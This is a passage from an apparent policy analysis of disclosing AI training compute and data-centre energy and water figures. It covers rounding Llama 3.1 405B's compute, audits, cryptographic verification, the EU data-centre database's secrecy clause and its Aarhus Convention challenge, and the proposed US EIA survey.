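Confidential reporting suits safety oversight fairly well but does much less for environmental accountability, which depends on publication. Publishing a rounded compute figure would hide less from rivals than one might expect, and it would be of little use to environmental researchers studying any single model.

| Option | Aim it serves best | Harm or gap that remains |
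|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to a regulator | Safety oversight | Theft or leaks; nobody outside can check the figure |
| Published range | Showing which thresholds apply; adding up many models | Can reveal a large lead in efficiency |
| Publication after a delay | Forecasting, and outside checks on the regulator | Too late for buyers and for safety warnings |
| Industry total | Electricity planning | Can't compare models; may expose a company if few contribute |
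| Outside audit | Trust in a figure, published or not | More people see the secrets; the auditor may depend on the developer |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Agreements between rivals | Can miss undeclared chips; much of the technology isn't ready |

### Rounding $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If Meta had disclosed nothing about the training except the order of magnitude of its compute, the reporting rule would have needed a rounding method. Otherwise Meta could honestly have reported either $10^{25}$, by rounding down, or $10^{26}$, which is closer on a logarithmic scale. Reporting a band, "between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP", avoids this problem.

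A rival who guessed the middle of the band, about $3.2 \times 10^{25}$, would be wrong by at most a factor of 3.2. That is nearly as good as the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident", and slightly better than the factor of four a rival could get from a precise energy total alone. Publishing a rounded compute figure therefore reveals at least as much as publishing the energy total.

How much this matters depends on how efficient the developer is. A rival that trained an equally good model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP couldn't tell from the band which company had the better methods. But a rival that used $2 \times 10^{26}$ would learn that Meta needed at most half as much, and perhaps only a twentieth. Rounding therefore protects developers with ordinary methods but not those with a large lead, who have the most to lose.

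Reporting compute as a band also conceals little if the developer publishes a detailed energy figure with it. Meta's energy figure alone could narrow its compute to between $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ and $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

The band would be less useful to an environmental researcher. Assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and Epoch AI's allowances for server and building power, the band corresponds to 10–97 gigawatt-hours. With the same allowances, the estimate for the real run is about 42. Two models in the same band could differ almost tenfold in energy use, so the researcher couldn't rank them. If the researcher also didn't know the location, emissions could range from about 200 tonnes on Sweden's grid to 68,000 on Poland's.

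Researchers can estimate the total compute of many models more accurately than that of a single model, because some of the errors cancel. If 50 models were spread evenly across the band on a logarithmic scale, a researcher who assumed the average for each would typically estimate the total to within about 10%. Errors that affect every model in the same way, such as assuming the wrong chip, would not cancel.

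A safety regulator could see that the model was above the EU's threshold and below California's, and so decide which duties apply. But it would miss a fivefold increase from $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ to $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP between one model and the next, and an increase that large is a good reason to repeat a safety assessment.

The regulator also couldn't check the report properly. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours could have produced at most $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the hardware records are consistent with every value in the band. From an exact figure, the regulator could calculate a plausible utilisation of about 35%. A false claim of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ would imply a utilisation of 11%, which the regulator would question. Regulators therefore need more precision than the public does, and on the EU's form developers report compute to the AI Office to two significant figures.

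### Delays, totals and audits

Delaying disclosure makes a figure less useful to rivals. If training efficiency improves about fivefold a year, a two-year-old figure describes methods roughly 25 times less efficient than current ones. OpenAI supplied its measurements for GPT-3 about a year after releasing the model. A figure disclosed after training has finished also can't help anyone sabotage the run.

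If developers published figures after a one-year delay, buyers might receive them only for models they no longer wanted. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-4.5 with a stronger model after six months. Late figures would still help someone forecasting electricity demand, and outsiders could use them to check whether a regulator had overlooked something.

An industry total hides each company's figure only if enough companies contribute to it. If only two developers trained models in a state, each could subtract its own electricity use from the state total to get the other's. Statistical agencies usually withhold such totals. So few companies train leading models that agencies might be able to publish a national total but not most state totals.

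An audit makes a figure more credible, whether the figure is public or confidential. Audits would be especially useful for training emissions per token, because an auditor could compare the developer's confidential forecast of token use with later actual use. Audits are hard to make independent, however, as METR's reliance on Anthropic's own evidence showed.

### Proving a total without publishing it

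Governments that don't trust each other may want stronger evidence than a declaration or an audit. In one approach, an inspector checks random parts of a training run:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used between one save and the next.
2. It immediately gives the inspector a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short string that would change if anyone altered the record, but it reveals nothing useful about the contents.
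3. After training, the inspector picks segments at random. The developer reruns them in a secure facility, and the inspector checks that each rerun ends very close to the saved parameters.

If a share $f$ of the segments is false, the chance that $n$ random checks will find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5% of the segments were false, 60 checks would catch the developer about 95% of the time. If the run had 10,000 equal segments, those checks would repeat 0.6% of the training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-3. The inspector would need a substantial cluster, though a government could afford one.

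This method can show that the declared training took place, but not that the developer did no other training on chips it never declared. Inspectors would also need to count the chips, and ideally each chip would keep a signed record of how much computation it had done. Such records require hardware that the owner can't tamper with, and most chips now in use weren't designed for this.

A zero-knowledge proof could reveal even less. It lets a developer prove a statement, such as "training this model took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP", without disclosing anything else. But generating the proof usually takes far more computation than the work it proves, so the method is impractical for a whole frontier training run.

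Proving a compute claim also doesn't remove the commercial harm. If Anthropic had proved that Claude Fable 5.1 stayed under its $10^{26}$ ceiling, rivals would have had much better evidence that Anthropic was more efficient than they were. Such proofs therefore make the most sense between governments, or between a developer and its regulator.

### The EU's data-centre database

The EU's database of data centres, which opened in September 2024, is the best real-world test of confidential reporting. Operators report energy use, water use, waste heat and other indicators under the revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. The database covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, whether or not they run AI, but it has no figures for individual models.

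Under the Commission's first draft of the detailed rules, in December 2023, the data was to be "published in aggregated form". *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed the same new article. It would make all information about individual data centres confidential on commercial grounds, and so unavailable through freedom-of-information requests. The Commission adopted the article almost word for word as Article 5(5) of its March 2024 regulation. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the figures for each site.

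AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson acknowledged using parts of the proposals but said the aim had always been to respect business secrets. That is partly fair, since the first draft already planned to publish only aggregates. But the added clause barred authorities from releasing the unpublished figures on request, which goes further than leaving them out of a public database.

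Sources close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission also feared operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures. But even without such publication, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If that 80% applies evenly across sites, the database had good data for about 29% of the data centres it should cover.

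The low reporting rate shows that Article 5(5)'s promise of confidentiality wasn't enough to make operators comply, though even fewer might have reported if their figures were going to be published. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program suggests that governments can both require and publish site-level figures. Penalties for failing to report would probably have done more to fill the database than the promise of confidentiality did.

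### The challenge under the Aarhus Convention

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by governments. He couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection as a commercial secret.

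Irion's objection seems right. The EU directive that implements the convention lets authorities withhold commercial secrets, but it requires them to interpret that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in each case. Article 5(5) instead makes every indicator for every site confidential in advance. The directive also doesn't let authorities use commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions into the environment. A court might not count electricity use as an emission, so the objection is stronger for some indicators than for others.

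In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking her to delete what they called Microsoft's amendment (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). The Commission was already revising the rules to introduce a public rating for each data centre. Its March draft, *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (European Commission, 2026), kept the secrecy clause but made an exception for information on the new label, "in the form in which it appears on the label". The draft also exempted data centres used only for defence and civil protection from reporting, which addresses the most serious security concern more directly than a general secrecy rule does.

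The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that the label grades each site from A to G on two ratios, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. Further indicators include the source of the energy and whether the site is ready to supply its waste heat to others.

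Ratios don't show how much water a site uses in total. A data centre with a steady computing load of 100 megawatts could use 88 million litres of water a year and still get an A for water, because it used only 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. A one-megawatt site that used 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour would get a G, although it used only 13 million litres a year. Residents worried about their water supply need the total, which stays secret.

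The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September, and both sides criticised it. CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) gives the industry's main complaint in its title. Nine days later, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports announced that it had taken the Commission to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. The newsroom's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the labels "conceal more than they reveal" and that the Commission should release the underlying figures.

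Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object to the regulation, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The regulation still contained Article 5(5), and WeMove's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged people to press for an objection by 9 November. Unless either institution blocks the regulation, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. A separate consultation on minimum performance standards closes on 14 December, as ManagEnergy notes, so the confidential data may soon help set the standards that data centres must meet.

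### What secrecy costs

If developers report figures confidentially, outsiders can't correct them. For example, outsiders can see the oddly low utilisation of Meta's smaller Llama models only because Meta published their chip-hours. If Meta had reported those hours only to a regulator, the regulator's staff would have had to notice the problem themselves.

The EU's experience suggests that regulators may not have the means to verify reports. The March draft called for automatic checks and warning messages when operators enter their data, but it left certification or auditing to a later review. It also let operators leave out indicators they couldn't measure for technical reasons during the first three reporting periods, much like the "N/A" option for AI developers. Countries can run their own reporting schemes and pass the data on to the European database, so two systems with different levels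 of security may hold the same sensitive figures.

Researchers have to estimate figures that officials already know. Alex de Vries-Gao, who produced the 3 watt-hour estimate for ChatGPT, told Schmidt and Joyner that "you typically have to bend over backward to come up with any numbers". The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about each site, subject to trade-secret rules, but few operators do. In late 2025, 44 of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026), which describes the country as one of the more transparent in Europe.

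Secrecy is easier to justify for a model's compute than for a building's annual water use, which reveals very little about how a company trains its models. A single confidentiality clause for everything companies report protects both equally.

### The proposed American survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, also plans to publish only totals, but for a different reason. It wants to measure how much electricity data centres use nationally, and totals are enough for that.

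EIA began with three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site, including its electricity use, servers and cooling. EIA wrote to Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, who had asked for a mandatory survey, that the pilots would show which questions produced good data and that it then planned to make a survey mandatory.

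On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports from the Federal Register notice that the survey would cover data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment and have about 1,400 respondents. They would spend an average of 8.7 hours a year on it, compared with about 333 hours for the Commerce Department's abandoned reports. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that a campus of buildings sharing power and cooling would also count as a data centre.

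The notice doesn't say whether companies would have to answer, although EIA had earlier planned to make the survey mandatory. If it is voluntary, the companies least willing to discuss their electricity use could ignore it. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to collect the first data later that year.

Even national totals would be an improvement, because the government's main estimate of data-centre electricity use relies on input data from commercial research firms (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026). The totals would be more useful if EIA separated training from inference, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in June in *Information is Power* (2026). A national split would show which use is growing without exposing any one developer's methods. EIA has not yet published a list of questions,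 so it isn't clear whether the survey will separate the two.

EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency may use data collected under this law only for statistics, and an employee who deliberately leaks a company's answers can go to prison for up to five years, so companies have good reason to trust that their answers will stay confidential. The statistics-only rule also means that EIA couldn't give a developer's answers to a safety or environmental regulator for use against the company, even if they showed that it was breaking the law.
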